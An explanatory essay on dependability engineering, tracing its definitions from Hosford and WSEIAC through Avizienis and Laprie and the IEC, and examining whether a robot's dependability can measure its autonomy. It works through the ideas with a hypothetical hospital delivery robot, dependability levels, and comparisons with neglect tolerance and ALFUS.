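# Dependability as a measure of how much autonomy a robot can be trusted with

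## What dependability, autonomy and trust mean

In engineering, dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, the study of machines that keep working when parts of them fail, and it covers several older ideas, such as reliability and safety. Some roboticists use it as a measure of autonomy, reasoning that the more dependable a robot is, the longer an operator can leave it to work without supervision, meaning without anyone watching it or standing ready to help. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the terms mean, and engineers define most of them more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech.

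### Two definitions of dependability

Engineers still use the two definitions of dependability in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, which came out of an effort begun in 1980 to agree on common terminology. The original definition is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Service means the system's behaviour as its user perceives it, and the user may be a person or another machine. The word "justifiably" matters because people may trust a system that nobody has examined, and their trust does not make it dependable.

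That definition is hard to apply to a system that has just failed. Every real system fails sometimes, and after any breakdown one could argue that the trust was never justified. Avizienis and colleagues therefore add an alternate definition, on which a system is dependable if it can keep its failures from becoming more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This supplies a threshold. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot stalls in a corridor about once a month, and somebody has to walk down and restart it. If the hospital has agreed to put up with one stall a month, the robot has failed and is still dependable. If it stalls every night, or stalls once across the doors of an operating theatre during an emergency, the hospital has what the authors call a dependability failure. (They print the definition once with "and" between "frequent" and "severe", and once with "or". The "or" has to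 be right, since otherwise a machine that killed somebody once in ten years would pass.)

Somebody has to choose the threshold, and can choose badly. Avizienis and colleagues want the specification to state how frequent and severe failures may acceptably be, for particular classes of faults and a particular environment of use. They count an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault in the specification. Their example is the AAS, a planned replacement for ageing air traffic control systems in the United States. Its first requirement allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, while the new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as much. One therefore cannot judge dependability from the machine alone, because the same robot may be dependable enough to carry linen but not to carry blood for a transfusion.

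### Five attributes, and sometimes a sixth

Avizienis and colleagues divide dependability into availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical robot, a wheeled cabinet that carries medicines and blood samples between a hospital's pharmacy, laboratory and wards from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Nobody watches it, but a technician is on call at home.

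Availability is readiness for correct service. It is lacking when a nurse calls the robot and it doesn't come because a dirty contact on the charging dock has left its battery flat. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and it fails when the robot sets off with a blood sample and halts on the way. A robot can have one without the other. If it freezes for ten seconds every quarter of an hour, it is working almost 99 percent of the time, so its availability is good, but it cannot complete a twenty-minute errand without freezing. A robot that runs for six months without failing and then waits two months for a spare part has high reliability but low availability.

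Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Such a consequence would follow if the robot took a dark corner too fast and knocked down a patient, who broke a hip. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or when the two cannot be compared on a common scale. They would call a late load of linen a minor failure, because the harm is about as large as the benefit of delivering it on time.

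Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system. If a software update stops halfway and leaves the robot with half of the new ward list and half of the old one, the robot has lost integrity, even if it hasn't misdelivered a parcel yet. Improper alterations can be accidental, as in this case, or deliberate, such as tampering by an intruder.

Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. If a hospital robot's wheel motor burns out inside a unit that only the manufacturer may open, a ten-minute repair can take three weeks. A robot can also have poor maintainability without ever breaking down, for example if the hospital opens a new wing and nobody can add it to the robot's map without shipping the robot away.

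Some lists of dependability attributes add confidentiality, the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues include it in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (2004). Avizienis and colleagues introduce it when they discuss security, which they treat as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The approaches differ because dependability engineers were first concerned with accidents and security engineers with secrets. The delivery robot's camera could send pictures of patients to a stranger while every parcel arrived on time. A hospital would call that a serious failure, but an engineer who only wants to know how long the robot can work alone might leave confidentiality out.

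The International Electrotechnical Commission defines dependability differently again. Its online vocabulary, Electropedia, lists the core attributes as reliability, maintainability, supportability (roughly, how well the owner can keep the equipment supplied with parts and skilled staff) and the availability that results from them. It includes safety and integrity only "in some cases". Two engineers who report a robot's dependability may therefore mean different things, so it is worth checking whether either figure covers safety.

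Improving a robot on one attribute can also make it worse on another. If the hospital sets its robot to stop whenever anything moves within three metres, the robot will hurt almost nobody, but it will also make almost no deliveries. Avizienis and colleagues name availability and safety as a conflicting pair. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which applies the same five attributes to software agents built on language models, measures each attribute separately because of such conflicts. Since nobody can rule out every fault, Avizienis and colleagues treat all five attributes as matters of degree and probability. In 2004, they thought the field had not yet agreed on how to measure them.

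### From fault to failure

A failure is a departure from correct service that the user sees. An error is a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose the delivery robot tracks its position partly by counting wheel turns, and a programmer introduced a fault by giving the count too little memory, so that it jumps back to zero after twenty-five kilometres. The fault lies dormant for months because the robot covers ten kilometres a night and staff reset the count every morning by switching the robot off. Over a holiday weekend nobody switches it off, and on the third night the count rolls over just as the robot returns to its dock. The fault is now active and has produced an error, a position estimate that is forty metres out. A nurse would notice nothing, because the robot is standing still. The failure occurs when ward 6 calls and the robot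 drives off and unlocks its drawer outside ward 2.

An error does not always lead to a failure. If the software had compared a laser scan of the walls with its map before the robot moved off, it would have corrected the wrong estimate and nobody would have known. The chain can also continue beyond the robot. For ward 6, the missing antibiotic is an external fault that may cause errors and failures in the ward's own work.

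Identifying faults and failures takes judgement. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so an investigator could name either the short counter or the test plan, which never let the robot run for more than one night. Failures can be disputed too. If the specification requires delivery to the ward door, and the ward locks its door at night, a robot that leaves its parcel in the corridor has met the specification but still failed, because the specification did not describe what the hospital needed. Anyone who wants to count a robot's failures has to settle cases like this first.

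Lussier and colleagues sort faults into physical, design and interaction faults. A worn bearing is a physical fault, the short counter is a design fault, and a porter keying in the wrong ward is an interaction fault. The proportions vary with the kind of system. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell for a computing congress, gives figures for failures caused by non-malicious faults. In systems such as back-end servers, development faults cause about 60 percent of such failures. In airliners and telephone networks, human interaction faults are the leading cause, at 40 to 50 percent, though these often go back to development faults. Taking the operator away from a robot presumably removes some interaction faults, but it also removes the person who would have caught other faults in time.

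Sources define these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the international software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces a wrong result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. In this usage, the programmer's slip is the error and the short counter is the resulting fault.

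### Autonomy and automation

Lussier and colleagues found that common definitions of autonomy, such as the "ability to self-manage", did not suit the robots they had in mind, so they wrote a functional one. In their definition, an autonomous system selects and executes actions through one or more of four functions: planning, execution control, situation recognition and diagnosis, and it may also learn.

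In the delivery robot, planning would put the night's errands in order and choose a route for each. Execution control would break "deliver to ward 6" into smaller steps (call the lift, enter, drive to the desk) and try the other lift if the first does not come. Situation recognition would identify circumstances that affect the job, for instance that the people filling the corridor are a resuscitation team. When the wheel count and laser scan disagree, diagnosis would work out which is wrong. Learning, on this account, improves the models that the other functions use but makes no decisions itself. For example, it could use data from past nights to estimate how slow each lift is.

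*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes automation, which copes with variation that its designers anticipated, from autonomy, which involves active decision making. A cart that follows a magnetic strip on the floor is automated in this sense. If somebody parks a bed on the strip, the cart stops and waits. Even if it has a bumper and a rule for what to do after a bump, a designer foresaw the bump and wrote the response in advance. Fong (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, a presentation on NASA's work in the field, likewise ties automation to command and control, such as a pre-planned set of instructions, and notes that a system can be automated without being autonomous. The boundary is not sharp. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a continuum from fixed automation to goal-directed agency, and a robot that picks from a stored list of three detours would fall somewhere along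 it.

How long a machine can run without people is a separate question. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) gives the driverless underground train as a case of mere automation, yet such a train can carry passengers all day with nobody in the cab. The cart on its strip might go longer between interventions than the delivery robot because it does less. Lussier and colleagues don't mention people in their definition of autonomy, but *Robotics* (2025), a draft vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as performing intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, "without human intervention". A note to that entry allows assessors to grade autonomy by the quality of decision making and by independence from humans. The delivery robot ranks higher than the cart on decision making, but the cart may rank higher on independence, which is what unsupervised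 time measures.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", meaning dependence together with a judgement that this much of it is acceptable. One system depends on another to the extent that the other's dependability affects its own. A ward's dependence on a robot can range from total, where any failure of the robot makes the ward fail, to none, where no failure of the robot can. The parties may write their judgement into a contract, make it without thinking, or make it against their will because they have no alternative.

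The more the ward trusts the robot, the less it needs means of tolerating the robot's failures, and Avizienis and colleagues treat the lack of such means as a measure of trust. By this measure, ward 6 trusts the robot little if it keeps antibiotics in an emergency cupboard and a porter on call, and a great deal if the management removes both, whatever the nurses think of the robot.

If the robot is not dependable enough, Avizienis and colleagues see three remedies: improve the robot, depend on it less, or add means of tolerating its failures. The technician at home is an example of the third. In these terms, withdrawing supervision means trusting the robot further, and the hospital has to decide how much dependence to accept.

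This is an odd sense of "trust", since most other writers use the word for a state of mind. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) treats trust as an attitude of the human and trustworthiness as a property of the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* makes the same distinction for trust between people. In this usage, trust is a person's willingness to depend on the robot, and trustworthiness is whatever in the robot would justify that willingness. The sceptical nurses on ward 6, for example, depend on the robot without trusting it.

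The encyclopedia also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that really is trustworthy. After a year without a wrong delivery, the hospital has good evidence for trusting its robot, but the short counter is still a fault, so the trust is justified without being well-grounded. If a hospital believed a brochure and happened to get a sound robot, its trust would be well-grounded but not justified. Avizienis and colleagues want trust to be both. In their scheme, preventing and tolerating faults gives a system the ability to deliver service that people can trust, while removing faults and forecasting the rest gives people grounds for confidence in that ability.

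Many philosophers would say that we rely on robots rather than trust them. We are disappointed when an alarm clock we rely on breaks, but someone we trust can betray us. Engineers can probably accept this distinction easily, since the hospital's decision is about reliance. Philosophers and engineers nearly agree about monitoring. According to the encyclopedia, beyond some threshold, the more we monitor people, the less we trust them.

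"Trustworthiness" has a narrow sense, which Avizienis and colleagues judged essentially equivalent to dependability in its goals, and a broader one. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and lists privacy and transparency among its characteristics, along with availability, reliability, safety and integrity. In writing on AI, the word also covers fairness and accountability, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) avoids it. Even in the narrow sense, people's trust in a robot may not match its trustworthiness. Hospital staff can trust a robot that doesn't deserve it, or have a porter watch a trustworthy one all night. Psychologists have run experiments to find out when people trust too much and when they trust too little.

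## How dependability became a measure

Dependability was being measured before it was defined in terms of justified trust. In *Measures of Dependability*, Hosford (1960) defined it as the probability that a system will be able to operate when needed. Hosford worked at Philco's Western Development Laboratories in Palo Alto and published in the journal *Operations Research*, whose readers found a definition useful only if it led to a number.

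### Three probabilities

"When needed" could mean at one moment, throughout a job, or for most of a job, so Hosford singled out three measures. Pointwise availability is the probability that the system is operable at a specified instant. Reliability is the probability that it does not fail during a given interval. Interval availability is the expected fraction of an interval during which it is operable.

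These can come apart for the same machine on the same night. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot fails on average once in 100 hours of work, a repair takes five hours on average, and both happen at constant rates, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.2 per hour. If a technician sees it working at 10 p.m., the probability that it is working t hours later is

$$A(t)=\frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}$$

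which gives 96 percent at 6 a.m. Averaged over the eight hours, the robot is operable 97.5 percent of the time. The chance that it gets through the whole night without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$, or 92 percent.

The two higher figures assume that the technician stays in the building and starts repairs at once. If the technician goes home and repairs wait until morning, the robot's reliability doesn't change, but the chance of finding it working at 6 a.m. drops to the same 92 percent, because an unrepaired robot is working at the end only if it never failed. Availability figures may therefore depend heavily on the repair crew, and can mislead anyone who wants to know how the robot does by itself.

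Hosford was mostly concerned with finding the probability that a system is operable when an interval begins, which is needed to calculate reliability or interval availability. This probability is easy to find if failure and repair rates never change, but most systems have one set of rates on duty, another when switched off and another while warming up. The delivery robot, for example, strains its motors at night and stands on its dock by day, when people can get at it. Hosford gave an equation for the starting probability in systems that repeat the same cycle of intervals.

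### Dependability as a factor in weapon effectiveness

In September 1963, the US Air Force Systems Command set up the Weapon System Effectiveness Industry Advisory Committee (WSEIAC), with about fifty people in five task groups. The Air Force was buying missiles that cost too much to test in large numbers, and most could be used only once, so it had to predict whether they would work. WSEIAC's *Chairman's Final Report* (1965) shows how badly the existing methods could go wrong. A recent requirements document had set minimum probabilities separately, and when the committee combined them, it found that a system working less than 4 times in 100 would have been acceptable. Five independent requirements of 50 percent each are enough to produce a figure that low.

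WSEIAC's remedy was a single figure, system effectiveness, which depends on three factors. Availability describes the system's condition at the start of a mission, when the call for the mission comes at a random time. Dependability describes the system's condition during the mission, given its condition at the start. Capability describes the results of the mission, given the system's condition during it.

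Each factor is conditional on the one before, so they combine by the ordinary rules of probability. One lists the states the system can be in and writes $a_i$ for the probability of starting in state i, $d_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state i to state j during the mission, and $c_j$ for the probability of achieving the objective in state j. Effectiveness is then

$$E=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,d_{ij}\,c_j$$

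or, in matrix form, an availability vector times a dependability matrix times a capability vector.

Suppose the hospital sends its robot from the wards to the laboratory with a batch of blood samples. The robot can be fully working, slow because one of its two laser scanners has failed, or stopped. For simplicity, only its condition at the end of the run counts, and nobody repairs it on the way. All the numbers are invented.

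| Condition at the start | Chance of starting this way | Ends fully working | Ends slow | Ends stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.06 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Stopped | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns are the dependability matrix. Multiplying them by the starting chances gives a probability of 0.855 that the robot ends the run fully working, 0.081 that it ends slow and 0.064 that it ends stopped. If the samples arrive in time in 98 percent of the runs that end fully working, 70 percent of those that end slow and none of those that end stopped, effectiveness is 0.855 × 0.98 + 0.081 × 0.70, or about 0.89.

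Effectiveness would rise to 0.95 if the hospital made sure that every run started with a fully working robot, but only to 0.92 if it prevented all deterioration during the run and left the starting chances unchanged. In this case, the hospital should spend its money on the charging dock and the morning inspection.

Dependability in this scheme is a table of numbers. To reduce it to one number, somebody has to pick a starting state and decide which final states are acceptable. For a robot that starts fully working, dependability is 0.98 if a slow robot is acceptable to the hospital and 0.95 if it isn't. WSEIAC's glossary allows such choices, since dependability can be stated as a probability, several probabilities or some other measure that suits the mission.

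WSEIAC also distinguished true availability, the probability that a system is usable, from apparent availability, the probability that people think it is. A robot sitting on its dock with a green light and a dead battery has only apparent availability. The committee left psychological effects out of its measure. It observed that a hidden squadron of "wooden missiles" might deter an enemy but would be no use in a war, and it did not try to put a value on deterrence. Dependability in WSEIAC's sense is therefore independent of how much anyone trusts the system.

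It has little to do with safety either. A robot that halts in a corridor and a robot that knocks down a patient both fail to deliver the samples, so neither contributes to effectiveness. An analyst could give the collision its own state, but the final figure would be the same.

The committee admitted that it could not tell the Air Force what probability was high enough, and recommended further study. In its worked example, which compares two ways of basing missiles, it assumed that historical records would yield accurate estimates, but it called such assumptions "highly questionable" and said that no adequate records existed. For systems with few tests, such as a new spacecraft, one of its task groups suggested calculating dependability from conservative estimates of hardware reliability.

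The US Army soon built a handbook on cost-effectiveness studies around the same three factors. *A Computerized Approach to Simulating System Effectiveness* (Balachandran, 1971) extended the method to deal explicitly with randomness in the three matrices.

The US military's standard vocabulary, MIL-STD-721, keeps the same division between the start of a mission and the mission itself. Its revision C, the US Department of Defense's *Definitions of Terms for Reliability and Maintainability* (1981), defines availability as the degree to which an item is operable and ready to be committed at the start of a mission called for at a random time. The definition excludes mission time, for which it refers the reader to dependability. The matching definition of dependability, which the software firm Squoring quotes from the international software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, is the degree to which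 an item can perform its required function at any random time during a specified mission profile, given that it was available at the start. The Department withdrew revision C in December 1995, but this way of thinking about dependability is still close to what a robot's operator wants to know. The operator can check the robot before leaving, but also needs to know whether it will go on working afterwards.

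### How computing took over the word

Computer engineers had worked on the same problems under other names. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace the history back to the first electronic computers in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a forerunner of the 2004 paper. The parts of those computers were so unreliable that engineers ran calculations in duplicate and compared the results, or in triplicate and took a vote. In 1967 Avižienis combined such techniques into the concept of a fault-tolerant system. The paper describes the introduction of coverage, the probability that a system handles a fault successfully once it has occurred, as the major event in reliability modelling. All of this came before any agreement on the field's overall aim.

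The effort to agree on terms for dependability began in October 1980, when the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an umbrella body for national computing societies, founded Working Group 10.4 on dependable computing and fault tolerance. The group's aims include assessing dependability through modelling and measurement. It formed a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology" with the fault-tolerant computing committee of the IEEE Computer Society, and the results were presented as seven position papers at a symposium in Santa Monica in June 1982. Laprie, the French computer scientist who did most to unify the terms, wrote in a list of milestones that the contributors included Avižienis, Hermann Kopetz, W. C. Carter and himself.

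Carter's paper defines dependability without using probability. It calls a system dependable if it is "trustworthy enough that reliance can be placed on" its service, as quoted by Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin in *Dependability of Autonomous Mobile Systems*. Laprie drew the position papers together in 1985 in *Dependable Computing and Fault Tolerance*, and followed it with a book. Rüdiger and colleagues also take a definition from Laprie's *Dependability* (1992), which requires that reliance be "justifiably" placed. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* and the 2004 paper then replaced reliance with trust. Each version is a little further from Hosford's definition, which a technician could have measured by timing a system.

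The computer scientists still used numbers, though. *Dependable computing* (Avizienis and Laprie, 1986) lists reliability, availability and safety as the "measures of dependability". Later texts call them attributes. The 1992 book added security to the list, along with a class of faults that people introduce on purpose to do harm. Since the mid-1980s, researchers had been exploring whether fault tolerance could protect computers against intruders as well as accidents, and from 1989 a series of working conferences brought the dependability and security communities together. Security was then divided into availability, confidentiality and integrity. Availability was already on the list, so the change added the other two. Of those two, only integrity stayed in the five-attribute list of 2004.

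Rüdiger and colleagues give a tidier history, in which each generation of machines brought roughly one new concern. They say reliability became an issue in the 1940s because of vacuum tubes, availability in the 1960s because people interacted more with computers, and safety in the 1970s because computers had begun to control nuclear plants and spacecraft. Internet connectivity, databases and mobile services then brought in security, integrity and maintainability. This is plausible as a sketch of what worried computer engineers, but maintainability was new only to computer scientists. WSEIAC had already defined it in 1965 as the probability that maintenance will bring an item to a specified condition within a given time. According to the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), the British standard BS 4778 even defined dependability as just reliability and maintainability together.

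The 2004 paper brought the two traditions closer together. Avizienis and colleagues called their definition in terms of acceptable failures a "quantitative definition", but it requires a threshold, not a score that combines the attributes. Because there were no agreed measures, they left the search for "unified measures" to future work.

The 2004 definition also dropped a condition that would have been useful for robots. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a system must avoid failures that are too frequent or too severe, and also outages that last longer than its users can accept. A stalled delivery robot may be out of service for only a minute if there is an attendant in the corridor, but the same stall can last until morning if there isn't. Removing the attendant doesn't make failures more frequent, so it reduces dependability under the 2004 definition only if a longer outage counts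 as a more severe failure.

### The standards bodies

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, adopted the term "dependability" through its work on maintenance. According to the IEEE, an engineers' association, the IEC formed Technical Committee 56 in 1965 to deal with reliability and maintainability and renamed it "Dependability" in 1989. In 1990, the IEC's *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary* gained a chapter called "Dependability and quality of service", which the committee had drafted with a joint group of the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.

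In that chapter, dependability is a collective term for availability and the things that influence it: reliability, maintainability and maintenance support (a maintenance organisation's ability to supply what a repair needs). It doesn't include safety or trust. This definition makes sense for a telephone network, because callers want a line whenever they pick up the phone and don't care whether the exchange never breaks or is quickly repaired.

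The difference is crucial for a robot that is supposed to work alone. A robot that stalls every hour and gets a push from an attendant within thirty seconds is available about 99 percent of the time. A robot that runs for 1,000 hours and then waits eight hours for a repair has about the same availability. In the IEC's terms, the attendant counts in the first robot's favour, as good maintenance support. The IEC also allows an "item", the thing whose dependability is being assessed, to include people in particular cases. A report could therefore give a single dependability figure for the robot and its attendant together, and readers could not tell from it how much of the work the attendant did.

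A note to the 1990 definition also restricts the term "dependability" to "general descriptions in non-quantitative terms". The chapter includes many quantities, such as mean time to failure, mean repair time and several kinds of availability, but they all apply to the individual attributes. An engineer following the note could describe a robot as 99 percent available but not as 99 percent dependable.

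The IEC has since replaced the definition twice. Electropedia's *dependability* (2015) defined it as the "ability to perform as and when required", added recoverability to the list, and included safety and security in some cases. Electropedia now marks that entry obsolete and refers to a new publication of June 2024. The current entry keeps the same short definition, which is close to Hosford's "able to operate when needed" without the probability. A note adds the computer scientists' idea that a dependable item is one in which there is "justified confidence". The ban on quantities is gone, but the new wording applies to the *attributes*, which can be expressed qualitatively or quantitatively. Similarly, IEC TC 56's list of standards includes one for mathematical expressions, IEC 61703, whose title covers reliability, availability, maintainability and maintenance support but not dependability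 itself.

### Did the measure begin around 1980?

Dependability has been used as a measure since at least 1960, when Hosford published an article that has "measures" in its title and defines dependability as a probability. Someone may well have measured it before him. WSEIAC's report of 1965 shows how to calculate with it. Tillman, Hwang and Kuo (1980) surveyed the models of system effectiveness that the US Air Force, Army and Navy had developed, and dependability was one of the attributes they classified. One account in the robotics literature, which dates the measure to work on fault tolerance and system reliability around 1980, is therefore at least twenty years too late.

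The term "dependability" is older than the committee work on shared concepts that began in 1980, though papers on computing usually trace it to that committee. The committee's work did not turn dependability into a measure. If anything, it weakened the link between the word and any particular number, since a single probability cannot cover safety, integrity and maintainability as well as continued operation. That was probably a worthwhile trade-off for people who design aircraft computers, but it left roboticists with a respected term and no agreed way to calculate it.

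Writing about mobile robots in 2008, Rüdiger and colleagues complained that the classical definitions supply no directly applicable and repeatable way to compute dependability. The complaint is fair to the computing definitions and the IEC's, but less fair to WSEIAC, whose procedure anyone can repeat after choosing a mission, a list of states and a probability for every move between them. Engineers could make those choices for a missile on a planned path. A robot that spends the night among patients, porters, trolleys and locked doors can get into far more states that matter, and it is hard to be sure that a list of them is complete.

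## Measuring autonomy by how long a robot can be left alone

An operator who cannot list every state a robot might get into can still ask how long it is reasonable to leave it alone. In *Dependability Levels on Autonomous Systems*, Zacharaki and Kostavelis (2017) define dependability as how far an operator can trust a system to work unsupervised for a stated length of time. They aim to quantify a robot's autonomy by measuring its dependability. On their account, a robot that people can leave for a week has more autonomy than one they can leave for an hour.

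### Trust for a stated time

Zacharaki and Kostavelis give two examples. The first is RAMCIP, a European research robot meant to assist older adults with early Alzheimer's disease. Its dependability is the trust people put in it to look after a patient for one day. The second is the Sample Fetching Rover, which was then part of the plans for bringing Martian samples to Earth. Controllers can reach a rover on Mars only during occasional communication windows, so it has to operate on its own between them.

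Engineers have to build a Mars rover that can get through fixed gaps between communication windows, but in a patient's home, somebody chooses how long to leave the robot alone. A daughter who is out from eight to six could ask a neighbour to look in at noon, and probably would if the robot had frozen the week before.

A woman who wants a robot to look after her father needs to know more than how long it can be left alone. Looking after him for a day might mean reminding him to take his tablets, or it might include noticing that he has left the gas on. The chance that the robot fails during the day might be one in fifty or one in a million. Anyone who trusts a robot for a day is assuming a particular job, a particular home and an acceptable risk, and all three may differ between two robots that are both trusted for a day.

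The word "can" in the definition is also ambiguous. It could refer to the trust an operator is willing to give or the trust the robot's behaviour would justify. Zacharaki and Kostavelis presumably mean the second, which is trustworthiness, since otherwise persuading an operator to trust a robot more would make it more dependable, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas (2017), in *Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management in Mediterranean Countries*, give a slightly different definition, which adds that the system performs its tasks "without systematic error". A systematic error recurs whenever the same conditions do, as with the hospital robot whose wheel count rolls over after twenty-five kilometres. A motor burning out at random is not systematic, though it also leaves the patient without help. Zacharaki and colleagues can't have meant to exclude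 such breakdowns, because their scale of dependability starts with how often components fail.

Much of this goes back to euRobotics' *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap For Robotics in Europe* (2014), a planning document from the association that represents European roboticists in their partnership with the European Commission. It defines dependability as the ability to perform given tasks without systematic errors. It suggests expressing the resulting trust as a mean time between failures, or by saying that "we trust it to look after a person for a day". Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas do not list the roadmap among their references. Their definition differs mainly by adding supervision. They also tie dependability to autonomy, whereas the roadmap's list of nine robot abilities has dependability and "decisional autonomy" as separate entries with separate scales.

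Both 2017 papers cite a 2013 textbook on fault-tolerant design by the computer scientist Elena Dubrova for the link between dependability and autonomy, but they describe it differently. In the conference paper, dependability "defines" the amount of autonomy a system retains, while in the journal article it is only associated with the amount a system *can* retain. Rüdiger and colleagues quote Dubrova's 2006 definition, under which a system is dependable if it can give its users the service its designers intended. That definition is close to the standard one in computing and doesn't mention autonomy, so the stronger claim seems to be the roboticists' own.

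### Six levels of dependability

Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas rank dependability from 0 to 5, and each level is a prerequisite for the next. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Level | What it requires | How a hospital's delivery robot might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing, since every system has some dependability | The designers have written down what the wards need |
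| 1 | Known mean time between failures for each component | The maker keeps operating logs and knows how long a wheel motor lasts |
| 2 | Safe stop when the robot detects a failure | The robot halts beside the wall when its laser scanner stops responding |
| 3 | Recovery from some failures, and reduced service after others | It restarts the scanner, or drives slowly on the one that still works |
| 4 | Recognising what a failure means for the task, and rearranging activities | With a weak battery, it takes the blood samples and leaves the linen |
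| 5 | Recognising what a failure means for the whole mission, and telling others | It reports that it can't reach ward 6, so that a porter can go instead |

Levels 0 to 2 mainly concern hardware and levels 3 to 5 software. For level 2, the paper recommends that designers rank components by how much their failure would matter and build in self-diagnosis. For level 3, it proposes a layer of software between the hardware and the control programs, such as the widely used Robot Operating System. This layer collects measurements from both sides and disables any subsystem that seems about to fail. Levels 4 and 5 call for modular software in which each component can report that it is unavailable, so the others can plan around it.

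The scale closely follows the one in the roadmap. The 2014 edition has two consecutive levels numbered 3, one for recovery from failure and one for graceful degradation, while Zacharaki, Kostavelis and Dokas use a single level 3 for both. *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap For Robotics in Europe* (2015), a later edition, corrects the numbering so that the levels run from 0 to 7. Both editions go one level higher than the 2017 scale, to "predictive dependability", where a robot predicts that a planned action may cause trouble and changes its plan. A delivery robot at this level might refuse a long errand because one of its motors was running hot.

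In the journal article, Zacharaki and Kostavelis apply their levels to the Autonomous Vehicle Emergency Recovery Tool (AVERT). According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, AVERT is a tool for police and emergency services to remove vehicles that block a bomb-disposal robot's access to tunnels, underground car parks and other confined spaces. Popular Science describes four autonomous bogies, or wheeled carriers, and a deployment unit that a bomb-disposal robot tows into position. The unit scans the suspicious vehicle with lasers.

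The assessment of AVERT is qualitative and doesn't produce a number of hours. AVERT is also an odd test for a measure based on time without supervision, because a robot can be under constant supervision with nobody near it. AVERT's users want to be far from a car that may explode, but they have good reason to keep watching the robot.

The levels don't specify a length of time either. Level 1 requires the builders to know how often components fail, and a robot that fails every ten minutes can meet this requirement. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two robots. One has no self-diagnosis and fails once in 2,000 hours. The other fails every three hours, works out how each failure affects the night's deliveries, rearranges them and calls for a porter. The first is at level 1 and the second at level 5, but a hospital with no porter at night should prefer the first, unless its rare failures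 are dangerous. The scale ranks robots by how well they deal with failures, which matters less when failures are rare. Dealing with a failure at level 5 also includes alerting people, which only helps if someone is available.

euRobotics supplied some of what is missing in a list of "parameters" that come after its levels. A robot's failures are "task critical" if its mean time to failure must be much greater than the typical task time, and "mission critical" if it must be much greater than the typical mission time. A delivery robot that runs for an average of 100 hours before failing has 300 times as long as it needs for a twenty-minute errand, but only twelve and a half times as long as it needs for an eight-hour night. It could be good enough for errands with a porter on duty and not good enough for a night alone. The roadmap doesn't specify how much greater "much greater" is.

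### Other measures of autonomy

The measure most similar to unsupervised time is neglect tolerance, which Olsen and Goodrich described in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It is how long an operator looking after several robots can ignore one of them before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Researchers can measure it by letting the operator attend to the robot, then taking the operator away and recording how the robot's performance changes over time.

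The result helps determine how many robots one person can run. If a robot can be left alone for twenty minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one operator could in principle run five. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used measurements of this kind to predict how well teams of robots would perform in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005).

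A robot left alone may stop working because it has broken down or because it has carried out its last instruction and is waiting for another. A short neglect tolerance could therefore mean that the robot is unreliable or that it can't find its own tasks. Averages can also hide failures. If nine robots in ten work perfectly and the tenth stops in the first minute, average performance is still about 90 percent. That may be acceptable for a fleet of lawnmowers, but not for a hospital whose only robot has stopped while carrying a blood sample.

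Some measures are based on communication instead. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) reviews a formula that gives a robot a higher score when it spends a smaller share of the mission in contact with its controllers and when a smaller share of its messages carries control information. Reliability affects the score only if failures make the robot call for help, so a rover that tips over and falls silent would score well.

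The US National Institute of Standards and Technology convened a working group that produced ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* describes the three dimensions of ALFUS as environmental complexity, mission complexity and human independence. A cart that runs all night on a magnetic strip would score high on human independence and low on the other two, so ALFUS can distinguish it from a robot that finds its own way. Reliability isn't one of the dimensions, but a robot that often breaks down would presumably score lower on human independence, since people have to rescue it.

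ALFUS is hard to apply. According to RoboticLab, it has no standard way to break missions into tasks, no common scoring scales and no rule for combining scores into a final level, and some subtasks count towards more than one dimension. Two companies could therefore use it in good faith and get different results for the same robot.

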